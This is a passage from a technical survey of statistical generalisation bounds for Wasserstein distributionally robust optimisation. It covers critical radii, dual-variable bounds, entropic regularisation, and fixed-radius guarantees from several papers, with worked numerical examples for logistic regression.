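$$C\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\le\;\rho\;\le\;\frac{\rho_c}{2}-C\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on the class and on $P$, and $\rho_c$ is a critical radius, defined below.

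The assumption about maxima is hard to verify and easily violated. Le and Malick show that its first half is equivalent to the set of maximisers changing continuously with the loss. If a loss has two peaks and a small change in the weights makes the lower peak the higher one, the maximiser jumps and the assumption fails. Azizian and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption, for radii below a positive constant that they don't specify. That version can cover networks with smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, but not those with rectified linear units.

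### Continuous losses and general costs

Le and Malick drop the differentiability assumption. They allow any compact data space and any continuous transport cost $c(z,z')$ that is zero only when $z=z'$. The losses must be continuous, and the class of losses must be compact in the sup-norm with a finite Dudley integral $I$. Rectified linear units, max-pooling and the hinge loss qualify, but the 0–1 loss does not because it is discontinuous.

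Their radius limits the average transport cost, so it is written here as a budget $B$, with $B=\rho^p$ when the cost is $\|z-z'\|^p$. Let $R_n^{(B)}(f)$ and $R^{(B)}(f)$ be the worst-case risks around $P_n$ and $P$ with that budget. The critical radius, also measured as a cost, is

$$B_{\rm crit}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\Big[\min\big\{c(z,z'):z'\text{ maximises }f\big\}\Big].$$

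If $B_{\rm crit}>0$, there is a constant $\lambda_{\rm low}>0$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $R(f)\le R_n^{(B)}(f)$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$, provided that

$$B>\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{B_{\rm crit}^2}.$$

With $M$ the largest absolute value that any loss in the class takes, the constants are

$$\alpha=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)\Big(I+\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta},\qquad \beta=\frac{96\,I}{\lambda_{\rm low}}+\frac{4M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac4\delta}.$$

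Everything here is explicit except $\lambda_{\rm low}$. A compactness argument shows that it exists but does not give its value. For a deep network, the theorem therefore guarantees a certificate once $n$ is large enough, but does not specify how large $n$ must be.

### How the radius absorbs the sampling error

The proof works on the dual formula, which minimises $\lambda B+\mathbb E_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]$ over $\lambda\ge0$. Here $\phi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}[f(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')]$ is the inner supremum.

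The first step is to show that the minimising $\lambda$ cannot be close to zero. In the population version of the problem, the slope of the objective at $\lambda$ is $B$ minus the average cost of the adversary's moves. At $\lambda=0$ transport is not penalised, so the adversary sends every point to a maximum of $f$, which costs at least $B_{\rm crit}$ on average. Le and Malick prove that the smallest average cost over the class tends to $B_{\rm crit}$ as $\lambda$ falls to zero. This is the difficult part, because the adversary's best destination can jump as $\lambda$ or $f$ changes, but compactness prevents these jumps from bringing the average cost below $B_{\rm crit}$ in the limit. One can therefore choose $\lambda_{\rm low}$ so that the average cost is at least $B_{\rm crit}/4$ for every loss and every $\lambda\le2\lambda_{\rm low}$. If $B\le B_{\rm crit}/4$, the objective cannot rise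 before $2\lambda_{\rm low}$.

To extend this to the sample, Le and Malick compare the empirical objective at two points, $\lambda_{\rm low}$ and $2\lambda_{\rm low}$. A convex function that is no higher at the second point than at the first attains its minimum at or beyond the first. The empirical objective is close to the population objective at both points for all losses at once, because $\phi_\lambda$ changes by at most $t$ when $f$ changes by at most $t$ everywhere. With the margin this comparison requires, the empirical minimiser is at least $\lambda_{\rm low}$ if $B\le B_{\rm crit}/4-\beta/\sqrt n$.

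Next comes the sampling error. Define

$$a_n=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F,\ \lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}}\frac{\mathbb E_P[\phi_\lambda]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]}{\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ is safe only because $\lambda$ stays away from zero. With $\mu=1/\lambda$, the ratio $\phi_\lambda/\lambda$ equals $\sup_{z'}[\mu f(z')-c(z,z')]$, which is bounded and Lipschitz in $\mu$ and $f$ together. A standard concentration inequality then gives $a_n\le\alpha/\sqrt n$ with high probability, and for every $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}$

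$$\lambda B+\mathbb E_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]\;\ge\;\lambda\Big(B-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big)+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\lambda].$$

An ordinary generalisation bound would carry the sampling error as a separate term. Here it is a multiple of $\lambda$, just like the budget, so it can be subtracted from the budget. Minimising both sides over $\lambda$ yields

$$R_n^{(B)}(f)\;\ge\;R^{(B-\alpha/\sqrt n)}(f)\;\ge\;R(f).$$

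The condition on $n$ ensures that some budget lies between $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and $B_{\rm crit}/4-\beta/\sqrt n$. The certificate still holds for budgets above this range, because the worst-case risk never decreases as the budget grows, but the proof no longer gives the middle inequality.

### Costs and distances

Both papers describe their radius as scaling like $1/\sqrt n$, but at order 2 Azizian and colleagues' radius is a distance (up to a constant factor) and Le and Malick's is a squared distance. A squared distance of $n^{-1/2}$ is a distance of $n^{-1/4}$, which for 50,000 samples is 0.067 instead of 0.0045. At order 1, the transport cost equals the distance, so Le and Malick's radius also scales like $n^{-1/2}$ as a distance.

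At order 2, the results also differ in how the sampling error scales with the radius. For a smooth loss and a small radius, the dual objective is about $R_n(f)+\lambda\rho^2+G^2/(4\lambda)$, where $G$ is the root-mean-square gradient, and its minimiser is $\lambda^*=G/(2\rho)$. If $G$ is bounded away from zero, $\lambda^*$ grows as the radius shrinks. Azizian and colleagues prove a lower bound on $\lambda$ proportional to $1/\rho$, which makes the sampling error in the squared radius of order $\rho/\sqrt n$. This error is smaller than $\rho^2$ once $\rho$ exceeds a multiple of $n^{-1/2}$. Le and Malick use the same $\lambda_{\rm low}$ for all small budgets, so their error stays at $\alpha/\sqrt n$ however small the budget is.

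Without the gradient assumption, the slower rate is the best possible. In the previous section's two-point example, half the mass is at 0 and half at 1, and the loss rises smoothly from 0 to 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Azizian and colleagues' theorem does not apply because the gradient vanishes at every data point. Le and Malick's theorem still applies because moving the mass at 0 to the maximum has a positive transport cost. For large $n$, the empirical risk is too low by at least $0.82/\sqrt n$ in 5% of samples. To raise the risk by that much, an adversary of order 2 has to move at least $0.82/\sqrt n$ of the mass by at least 0.4, at a total transport cost of at least $0.4^2\times0.82/\sqrt n\approx0.13/\sqrt n$. The allowed Wasserstein distance must therefore be at least $0.36\,n^{-1/4}$ for 95% reliability.

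The units also affect how far the certificate can overshoot. If every loss has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and the cost is $\|z-z'\|^p$, Le and Malick show that, for $B\le B_{\rm crit}/4-\alpha/\sqrt n$,

$$R_n^{(B)}(f)\le R(f)+L\Big(B+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At the smallest permitted budget the overshoot is thus of order $n^{-1/2}$ for $p=1$, but only $n^{-1/4}$ for $p=2$.

### The critical radius and constant losses

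Once the budget reaches $B_{\rm crit}$, the adversary can move the whole population to the maximum of some loss in the class. The worst-case risk of that loss then equals its maximum regardless of $P$, so the bound is useless for it. If the support of $P$ is the entire data space, $B_{\rm crit}$ is positive exactly when the class contains no constant loss.

This condition excludes many ordinary model classes. A network with all weights and biases equal to zero outputs 0 for every input, so its logistic loss is $\log2$ whatever the label. Every data point is therefore a maximiser, and $B_{\rm crit}=0$. The certificate holds trivially for this network, with $\log2$ on both sides, but because $B_{\rm crit}=0$ the theorem gives no guarantee for any other network in the class. Any class defined by an upper limit on the weights contains the zero network. A lower limit on the norm doesn't solve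 the problem, because if the biases of a layer of rectified linear units are negative enough, all the units stay off and the output is constant even when the weights are large.

Le and Malick defend the condition by noting that a predictor with zero loss everywhere is unrealistic. This is reasonable for trained models, but the theorem covers every loss in the class, which can include a constant loss from a useless model.

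If labels are fixed, constant outputs can make the exact bound false. Suppose that two classes are equally common in the population, that a share $s$ of the sample has the label $-1$, and that a network always outputs $b$. Its logistic loss is larger by $b$ on the label $-1$ than on the label $+1$, so

$$R_n(f)-R(f)=\big(s-\tfrac12\big)\,b.$$

The adversary cannot change this loss by moving inputs. Unless $s=\tfrac12$, one sign of $b$ makes the difference negative, and the certificate fails for that network at every radius. If relabelling has a finite cost $\kappa$, an adversary with budget $B$ can relabel mass $B/\kappa$, and a budget of $\kappa\,|s-\tfrac12|$ is enough to restore the bound for all constant outputs, including $b=0$. So a positive critical radius is sufficient but not necessary for an exact bound.

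In linear regression, letting the adversary change the response $y$ removes the difficulty, as it did for Gao's bound. The relevant vector in Le and Malick's constants is then $(\theta,-1)$, whose Euclidean norm is at least 1. The same vector appears in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* by Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), which studies models that predict a chosen percentile of $y$ rather than its mean. They find that, after the intercept is optimised, Wasserstein DRO adds a penalty proportional to $\rho\,\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$, which never vanishes. They prove out-of-sample guarantees of order $n^{-1/2}$ under moment conditions alone, so a model with this much structure does not even need a compact data space.

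### The constants for logistic regression

Linear models are the one case in which Le and Malick give numbers for $\lambda_{\rm low}$ and $B_{\rm crit}$. In logistic regression, $yx$ can again serve as the data point. Suppose that all data lie in a ball of diameter $D$ around the origin and that the adversary may move them anywhere in a ball of diameter $3D$. The cost is the squared distance, and $\omega$ and $\Omega$ are the smallest and largest values of $\|\theta\|^2$ in the class. The bounds are

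$$B_{\rm crit}\ge D^2,\qquad \lambda_{\rm low}\ge\frac{\omega}{8\,(1+e^{D\Omega})}.$$

For $D=2$ and $\omega=\Omega=1$, this gives $B_{\rm crit}\ge4$ and $1/\lambda_{\rm low}\le67$. Inserting these values, a single term of $\alpha$ comes to

$$48\cdot\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\cdot\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}=96\times67.1^2\approx432{,}000,$$

and the condition on the sample size becomes $n>16\times432{,}000^2/4^2\approx1.9\times10^{11}$, before counting the other terms. (The published bound on $\lambda_{\rm low}$ lets $|\theta^\top z|$ reach only 2, although it can reach 3 in the larger ball. With that corrected and the curvature computed exactly, $1/\lambda_{\rm low}$ is 89 and the requirement $5.7\times10^{11}$.) With 50,000 samples the smallest permitted budget would be above 1,900, while the squared distance between opposite ends of the adversary's ball is 36. Even with $1.9\times10^{11}$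 samples the budget would be 1, enough to move every data point by the full radius of the data.

These figures reflect the constants in the proof, not how logistic regression behaves. Part of their size depends on the choice of units, because $\alpha$ adds $M$, a loss, to $1/\lambda_{\rm low}$, a transport cost divided by a loss. Measuring cost in larger units shrinks the term just computed and enlarges another. But the ratio of $96M/\lambda_{\rm low}$ to $B_{\rm crit}$ stays the same, and that term alone requires nearly $4\times10^8$ samples.

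A direct calculation for the same class shows that a much smaller radius is enough. The loss varies by at most 1 over the data, and the Rademacher complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$, so the standard Rademacher bound gives $R(f)\le R_n(f)+6.1/\sqrt n$ for the whole class with 95% probability. The adversary can shift every point by $\rho$ in the direction $-\theta$. In that direction, the loss has a slope of at least $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$ at every data point, and the slope does not decrease during the shift because the loss is convex. The shift therefore adds at least $0.27\rho$ to the average loss. A radius of $23/\sqrt n$, measured as a distance, makes this increase large enough to cover the $6.1/\sqrt n$ term and give an exact bound. For 50,000 samples, that radius is about 0.10. This argument requires the loss to have a definite slope at every data point, which the loss of a deep network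 need not have.

The lower limit on $\|\theta\|$ also strongly affects the constants. For any nonzero $\theta$, however small, the loss is largest at the edge of the ball, so the critical radius stays above $D^2$ even when the loss is almost flat. The near-flatness shows up in $\lambda_{\rm low}$ instead. Halving the smallest allowed norm divides $\omega$ by 4, multiplies the leading term of $\alpha$ by 16, and multiplies the required sample size by 256.

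In bounds proved through concentration of the dual problem, the exponent of $n$ does not depend on dimension, but the constant $\alpha$ can. $I$ grows like the square root of the number of parameters $k$, so $\alpha/\sqrt n$ contains a multiple of $\sqrt{k/n}$, the quantity that made the covering-number bound uninformative for large networks. In a linear model, $k$ is the data dimension. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes these bounds as free of dimensional dependence, which is true only of the exponent. Le and Malick suggest that one could sharpen the constants by using the structure of particular models, or by considering only the few solutions that an optimiser selects.

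### Entropic regularisation

The supremum inside $\phi_\lambda$ is hard to compute and has kinks, so some researchers smooth it. They choose a reference plan $\pi_0$ that spreads the mass at each point $z$ over its surroundings, for instance by adding Gaussian noise, and charge the adversary $\varepsilon$ times the relative entropy between the chosen plan and $\pi_0$. In the dual problem a soft maximum replaces the supremum:

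$$\phi_\lambda^\varepsilon(z)=\varepsilon\log\mathbb E_{z'\sim\pi_0(\cdot|z)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Le and Malick also treat a second entropy term, with weight $\tau$, inside the transport constraint.

The dual argument still works, but the resulting bound is inexact. In the ordinary problem, leaving all the data in place incurs no penalty. When the reference plan $\pi_0$ includes Gaussian noise, the plan that leaves the data in place has infinite relative entropy, because it puts all its mass where $\pi_0$ puts none. The adversary can therefore no longer choose $P$, and the worst-case risk may be lower than the risk under $P$. For this reason, Le and Malick's bound covers distributions $Q$ that are close to $P$ in the regularised sense, and subtracts the entropy penalty from the risk under $Q$.

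Azizian and colleagues give a version that is easier to interpret and holds without the gradient condition or the assumption about maxima. If the noise level $\sigma$ and the weight $\varepsilon$ are proportional to $\rho$ and suitably small, the regularised worst-case risk is an upper bound on the smoothed population risk $\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\,\mathbb E_{z'\sim\pi_0(\cdot|z)}[f(z')]$. If we ignore the truncation of the noise at the edge of the data space, smoothing never lowers the average of a convex loss, so the ordinary certificate follows. For a loss whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $h$, smoothing can lower the risk by at most $h\sigma^2d/2$. This is of order $1/n$ if $\sigma$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, but it grows with the data dimension $d$.

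In Le and Malick's version, the budget must exceed $m_0$, the largest average cost of the noise at any point, and the regularised critical radius must exceed $4m_0$. For a constant loss, this critical radius reduces to the average cost of the noise, which is at most $m_0$, so classes containing the zero network are still excluded. Regularisation gives an explicit value for $\lambda_{\rm low}$, but this value shrinks like $e^{-M/\varepsilon}$. For losses up to 3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponential is about $10^{-13}$, and $\alpha$ contains the square of $1/\lambda_{\rm low}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the regularised problem closer to the original, but the sample size the theorem requires grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

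## Guarantees when the radius stays fixed

In the last three sections, the radius compensated for sampling error, so it could shrink as the sample grew. Here, an attack or a change in conditions after training determines the radius, so more data don't reduce it. The quantity to bound is now the robust generalisation gap $R^\rho(f)-R_n^\rho(f)$. Several of the theorems below instead bound the excess robust risk $R^\rho(\hat f)-\min_fR^\rho(f)$, where $\hat f$ minimises $R_n^\rho$. If the gap is at most $a$ in absolute value for every loss, the excess is at most $2a$.

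When $p=1$ and the loss grows at infinity at the rate of its Lipschitz constant $L_f$, the robust gap equals the ordinary generalisation gap at every radius $\rho$. Taking the worst case adds the same penalty, $\rho L_f$, to the expected loss under $P$ and under $P_n$, so the penalty cancels in the gap.

For other losses the dual formula gives a similar reduction. With $\phi_\lambda$ again denoting the inner supremum, $R^\rho(f)$ is the minimum of $\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\lambda]$ over $\lambda\ge0$, and $R_n^\rho(f)$ is the same with $P_n$ in place of $P$. Since $\lambda\rho^p$ appears in both,

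$$|R^\rho(f)-R_n^\rho(f)|\;\le\;\sup_{\lambda}\big|\mathbb E_P[\phi_\lambda]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]\big|.$$

Bounding the right-hand side is an ordinary generalisation problem for the functions $\phi_\lambda$, a class with one more parameter than $\mathcal F$. Because $\lambda$ can be any non-negative number, a proof must either limit its range or show that large values do not weaken the guarantee.

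### A limit on the dual variable

In *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, Lee and Raginsky (2017) bound the minimising $\lambda$. They assume that the data space has a finite diameter and that every loss lies between 0 and $M$ and has Lipschitz constant at most $L$. At the minimising $\lambda$, the dual value equals the worst-case risk, which exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $L\rho$. Because $\phi_\lambda\ge f$, the term $\lambda\rho^p$ can't be larger than this excess, so $\lambda\le L\rho^{-(p-1)}$.

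Changing $\lambda$ by some amount changes $\phi_\lambda$ by at most $\text{diam}^p$ times that amount, since no move costs more than $\text{diam}^p$. A covering argument over $f$ and $\lambda$ together then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R^\rho(\hat f)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R^\rho(f)\;\le\;\frac{48\,I}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,\text{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{\,p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

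where $I$ is Dudley's entropy integral for $\mathcal F$. Everything on the right shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ at a fixed radius, and for $p=1$ the radius drops out. For larger $p$ it appears in the denominator with the power $p-1$.

The adversary can add at most $L\rho$ to the risk of any loss in the class. Lee and Raginsky note that the excess robust risk of ordinary training is at most its ordinary excess risk plus $L\rho$. So the guarantee for Wasserstein DRO is better than the one for ordinary training only when the middle term is below about $L\rho$. The table gives the size of the middle term when the diameter is ten times the radius.

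| Order $p$ | Middle term | Value at $n=50{,}000$ | Samples needed to reach $L\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480\,L\rho/\sqrt n$ | $2.1\,L\rho$ | 230,400 |
| 2 | $4{,}800\,L\rho/\sqrt n$ | $21\,L\rho$ | 23 million |
| 10 | $4.8\times10^{11}L\rho/\sqrt n$ | $2.1\times10^{9}L\rho$ | $2.3\times10^{23}$ |

A loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ can vary by at most $10\,L\rho$ over this data space, so with 50,000 samples the bound is already uninformative at order 2.

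Most of this growth comes from the proof. The entropy integral over $\lambda$ runs up to the full range of $\lambda\,\text{diam}^p$, but $\phi_\lambda$ always lies between 0 and $M$, so accuracies coarser than $M$ need no covering. If the integral stops at $M$, the bound depends on the range of $\lambda$ only through the square root of a logarithm.

Lee and Raginsky also give a version without a common Lipschitz constant. It requires the class to contain at least one loss $f_0$ with $f_0(z)\le C_0\|z-z_0\|^p$ for some point $z_0$. The selected loss can't have a higher worst-case risk than $f_0$, which limits $\lambda$ to $C_0\,2^{p-1}\big(1+(\text{diam}/\rho)^p\big)$, with $\rho^p$ in the denominator. The upper limit $M$ on the losses is enough for a similar result without $f_0$, because $\lambda\rho^p$ is at most the worst-case risk and so $\lambda\le M/\rho^p$. The 0–1 losses of all threshold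 classifiers still don't qualify, because any two of them differ by 1 somewhere, so the sup-norm covering number is infinite.

In both forms the bound improves as the radius grows. An example from the same paper helps explain why a larger radius can make learning easier. The data are uniform on $[0,1]$ in the space $[0,2]$. One loss equals 1 everywhere, and the other is 0 below 1 and jumps to a large value $\alpha$ from 1 onwards. Ordinary training always picks the loss with the jump. But for $\alpha=10$, $p=1$ and $\rho=0.02$, an adversary can push every point within 0.2 of the jump across it, which raises the average loss to 2. The constant loss therefore has the lower robust risk. At a much smaller radius, the comparison would depend on the few samples closest to the jump.

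### A fixed price instead of a fixed radius

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) choose $\lambda$ in advance instead of searching over it. They train the model to minimise $\mathbb E_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]$, which penalises the adversary by $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost instead of limiting the total.

The adversary's problem is easy to solve when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is large enough. Take the cost $\tfrac12\|z'-z\|^2$ with the Euclidean norm, and suppose the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant $h$. The loss then curves upwards by at most $h$ in any direction, while the penalty $-\tfrac\lambda2\|z'-z\|^2$ curves downwards by $\lambda$ in every direction. For $\lambda>h$ their sum is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate. This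 removes the earlier concern that gradient ascent might stop at a lower local maximum and understate the worst case.

The certificate follows from two steps. Any $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound in the dual formula, and for a fixed $\lambda$ the class of functions $\phi_\lambda$ is no harder to cover than $\mathcal F$. With $B$ again denoting a budget for the average transport cost, with high probability

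$$R^{(B)}(f)\;\le\;\lambda B+\mathbb E_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]+\varepsilon_n\qquad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F\text{ and }B\ge0,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and contains the entropy integral. (The published $\varepsilon_n$ also has a factor $\lambda$ in front of that integral, which a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't require.) Let $B_n(f)$ be the average cost of the adversary's moves on the training data. At $B=B_n(f)$ the first two terms on the right are exactly $R_n^{(B)}(f)$, so the inequality bounds the robust gap by $\varepsilon_n$. At other budgets it is valid but looser. Sinha and colleagues also prove that $B_n(f)$ itself is close to its population counterpart, with an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ parameters.

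The restriction to small perturbations comes from the condition $\lambda>h$. At the adversary's best destination, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so no point moves further than $L/\lambda$, which is less than $L/h$. In logistic regression with fixed labels and a weight vector of length $s$, $L=s$ and $h=s^2/4$, so $L/h=4/s$. When $s=100$, the loss changes abruptly at the decision boundary, and the certificate is computable only for moves below 0.04. The inequality still holds for a lower $\lambda$ and larger moves, but there is then no reliable way to compute $\phi_\lambda$. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for networks of rectified linear units, so they use smooth activations.

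The experiments fit this description. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the chosen $\lambda$. The method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. The plots comparing the certificate with test performance leave out $\varepsilon_n$, so they show that the duality part of the bound is nearly tight but provide no evidence about the statistical part. The paper concedes that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. For a trained model, it suggests computing $\lambda B+\mathbb E[\phi_\lambda]$ on separate test data, which bounds the worst case over a ball around the test sample.

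### An expansion for small radii

The bounds so far don't become smaller when the adversary becomes weaker. An and Gao, in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (2021), look for bounds in which the robust part is proportional to the radius. The main idea is easiest to see at order 2 for losses whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $h$. Write $G_P(f)$ and $G_n(f)$ for the root-mean-square gradient norm in the population and on the sample. Applying the earlier gradient-penalty approximation to both worst-case risks gives

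$$|R^\rho(f)-R_n^\rho(f)|\;\le\;|R(f)-R_n(f)|+\rho\,|G_P(f)-G_n(f)|+h\rho^2.$$

An ordinary Rademacher bound controls the first term. Controlling the second requires a Rademacher bound for the class of squared gradient norms $\|\nabla f\|^2$. So a class of losses can have a small ordinary generalisation gap but a large robust one if its gradients are much harder to estimate than its values. An and Gao believe the second term was new in the literature.

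The general theorem for $p>1$ has the same structure. It assumes bounded, Lipschitz and piecewise smooth losses, a continuous distribution $P$, and a typical gradient size that stays above some $\eta>0$ for every loss in the class. The last condition is used to convert a bound on the error in the mean-square gradient into one on the error in its square root, and as before it rules out constant losses. Kinks in the loss add a residual for data near them. The theorem also covers $p=\infty$, where the relevant quantity is the average gradient norm. When $p=1$, the penalty $\rho L_f$ is the same for sample and population, so the bound has no gradient complexity term. The error then depends on how often the loss comes close to its steepest slope, and the remaining residual scales as a power of $\rho$ between 1 and 2.

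The residual $h\rho^2$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound approaches a positive number even though the true gap goes to zero under the conditions of Lee and Raginsky. With $h=1$ and $\rho=0.1$ the residual is only 0.01, but with $h=100$ it is 1, the entire range of a loss between 0 and 1. Sharply curved losses therefore weaken this bound, and they also limit Sinha and colleagues to certifying short moves.

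The same paper extends Gao's bounds for shrinking radii. It covers orders between 1 and 2, losses with kinks, and data from a Markov chain instead of independent samples. It also treats the robust optimisation problem from the section on duality, in which the adversary moves whole data points under a common budget and can't split them. For $p>1$, the worst-case risks of the two problems differ by at most

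$$\frac{2L}{n}\Big(\frac{L}{\lambda_n}\Big)^{1/(p-1)},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the minimising dual variable. The certificate carries over with this extra residual. One example is principal component analysis, which searches for the $k$ directions in which data vary most. The logarithm of the covering number is of order $kd\log n$ there, whereas an earlier bound for robust optimisation had an exponential dependence on $d$.

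### Hard and soft norm balls

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, remove the radius from the bound. They also allow transport costs that Lee and Raginsky's theorem doesn't cover. The adversary can't change the label, but can move an input up to distance $\epsilon$ at zero transport cost and further at a transport cost of $\psi(\|x'-x\|-\epsilon)$. If $\psi$ is infinite for every positive distance, this is the hard constraint of a pointwise attack. A finite $\psi$ gives a soft constraint, which lets the adversary leave the ball when an especially damaging input lies just outside. According to Birrell and Shen, earlier experiments found that soft constraints improve adversarial training. With $\epsilon=0$ and $\psi(t)=t^p$, the transport cost is that of an ordinary Wasserstein distance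 with fixed labels.

They assume that every loss lies between 0 and $M$ and has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ in the input, and that no permitted move costs more than $c_{\max}$. Under these assumptions, for every budget $B>0$ and every $s>0$,

$$\Big|\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R^{(B)}(f)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_n^{(B)}(f)\Big|<2D_n+s$$

with probability at least $1-2\exp(-2ns^2/M^2)$. The proof bounds the deviation for all losses at once, so $2D_n+s$ is also a bound on the robust gap of each loss. The excess robust risk of the trained model is at most $4D_n$ plus a similar slack and whatever error the optimiser leaves. If the allowed approximation error is divided equally between $f$ and $\lambda$, the complexity term is

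$$D_n=\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^M\sqrt{\log\Big[\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{c_{\max}\,\lambda_*(u/2)}{u}\Big\rceil+1\Big)\,N(u/2)\Big]}\;du,$$

with $N$ the sup-norm covering number of $\mathcal F$.

The dual variable $\lambda$ needs no limit, because $\phi_\lambda$ is almost equal to the pointwise robust loss $f_\epsilon$ when $\lambda$ is large. Leaving the ball by a distance $t$ raises the loss by at most $Lt$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda\psi(t)$, so for large $\lambda$ the adversary gains almost nothing by leaving. Let $\lambda_*(u)$ be the value such that $\phi_\lambda$ and $f_\epsilon$ differ by at most $u$ whenever $\lambda \ge \lambda_*(u)$. A proof then has to cover only the values of $\lambda$ below $\lambda_*(u)$, since $f_\epsilon$ approximates $\phi_\lambda$ to within $u$ for the rest. The threshold $\lambda_*(u)$ replaces the limit $L\rho^{-(p-1)}$, through which the radius entered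 Lee and Raginsky's bound.

For a cost $t^q$ with $q>1$, the factor in front of $N$ grows like $u^{-q}$, as if the model had $q$ more parameters. If $\psi$ also has a linear term, or grows exponentially, the effect is the same as adding one parameter. For the hard constraint, $\lambda$ drops out, and the result is an ordinary covering-number bound for the pointwise robust loss.

This is a large improvement for high orders. Take the setting of the table above, with a diameter of ten times the radius, 50,000 samples and losses whose range equals $L$ times the diameter. The contribution of $\lambda$ to the excess-risk bound is then about $2.8\,L\rho$ at order 2 and $7.3\,L\rho$ at order 10, where Lee and Raginsky's term was $21\,L\rho$ and two billion times $L\rho$. In exchange, the equal split can double the contribution of $\mathcal F$. (Order 1 violates the conditions on $\psi$ as written,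 but on a bounded input space one can redefine $\psi$ beyond the largest possible distance without changing any actual cost.)

Birrell and Shen conclude that moving from ordinary to robust training doesn't significantly weaken the statistical error bounds. This is correct for bounds based on covering numbers, but the generalisation gaps of the two kinds of training could still differ substantially in practice, because the bounds are far larger than either gap.

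A second set of theorems in the paper covers an adversary that can reweight the samples as well as move them, giving more weight to the inputs that are easiest to attack. These results apply only to classification, and their failure probability includes a term for each class because the sample must contain enough examples of every label.

### One particular shifted distribution

The worst-case risk over the whole ball can be a poor estimate of the risk under one particular shift in the data. Lee and Raginsky consider a user with labelled data from $P$ and only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution $Q$. If the shift transforms the inputs and leaves the relation between inputs and labels intact, the user can estimate $W_p(P,Q)$ from the inputs alone and take the estimate, plus a margin for error, as the radius $\hat\rho$. The excess risk under $Q$ is then at most $2L\hat\rho$ plus the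 terms of their main theorem. The margin for error depends on the dimension in the same way as in the containment argument, so it dominates in high dimension.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* separates the benefit of a larger radius from its cost. The order is 1, and the assumptions on the data and losses are essentially those of Lee and Raginsky's main theorem. Let $f_P$ be the loss with the lowest risk under $P$, and write $R_Q(f)$ for the risk under $Q$. With high probability, the excess risk $R_Q(\hat f)-\min_fR_Q(f)$ is at most

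$$L\max\{0,\,W_1(P,Q)-\rho\}+\big[R^\rho(f_P)-R(f_P)\big]+\big[\min_fR(f)-\min_fR_Q(f)\big]$$

plus a statistical error of order $n^{-1/2}$. (The paper writes the first term as $L$ times the distance from $Q$ to the ball around $P$, which at order 1 comes to the same thing.) The first term falls as the ball comes closer to $Q$, while the second is the price of robustness and rises with the radius. The third doesn't depend on the method. For ordinary training the corresponding bound has $L\,W_1(P,Q)$ in place of the first two terms.

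Increasing the radius $\rho$ up to $W_1(P,Q)$ lowers the first term by $L$ per unit and raises the second by at most the Lipschitz constant of $f_P$ per unit. Robust training therefore reduces the sum of these terms when the best model for the original data is flatter than the steepest model in the class. If $W_1(P,Q)=0.1$, $L=5$ and $f_P$ has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum is 0.5 at radius 0 and at most 0.1 at radius 0.1. If $f_P$ is as steep as the steepest loss in the class, the sum may not fall.

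The paper compares Wasserstein DRO with robust satisficing, where the user sets an acceptable loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. Robust satisficing selects the model whose loss rises above $\tau$ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the sample. Its bound is the tolerated excess loss plus $W_1(P,Q)$ times that rate of increase, which never exceeds $L$. In the cases studied, Wasserstein DRO does better when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

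### Losses without a Lipschitz constant

All the bounds with a Lipschitz constant fail for a loss that jumps, and they are loose for one that is steep in only a few places. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the constant by a function. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest amount by which the loss can rise when any one sample moves by at most $t$, and set $g(s)=\Delta(s^{1/p})$, the largest rise available at transport cost $s$. If $\bar g$ is the smallest concave function above $g$, then

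$$R_n^\rho(f)\;\le\;R_n(f)+\bar g(\rho^p).$$

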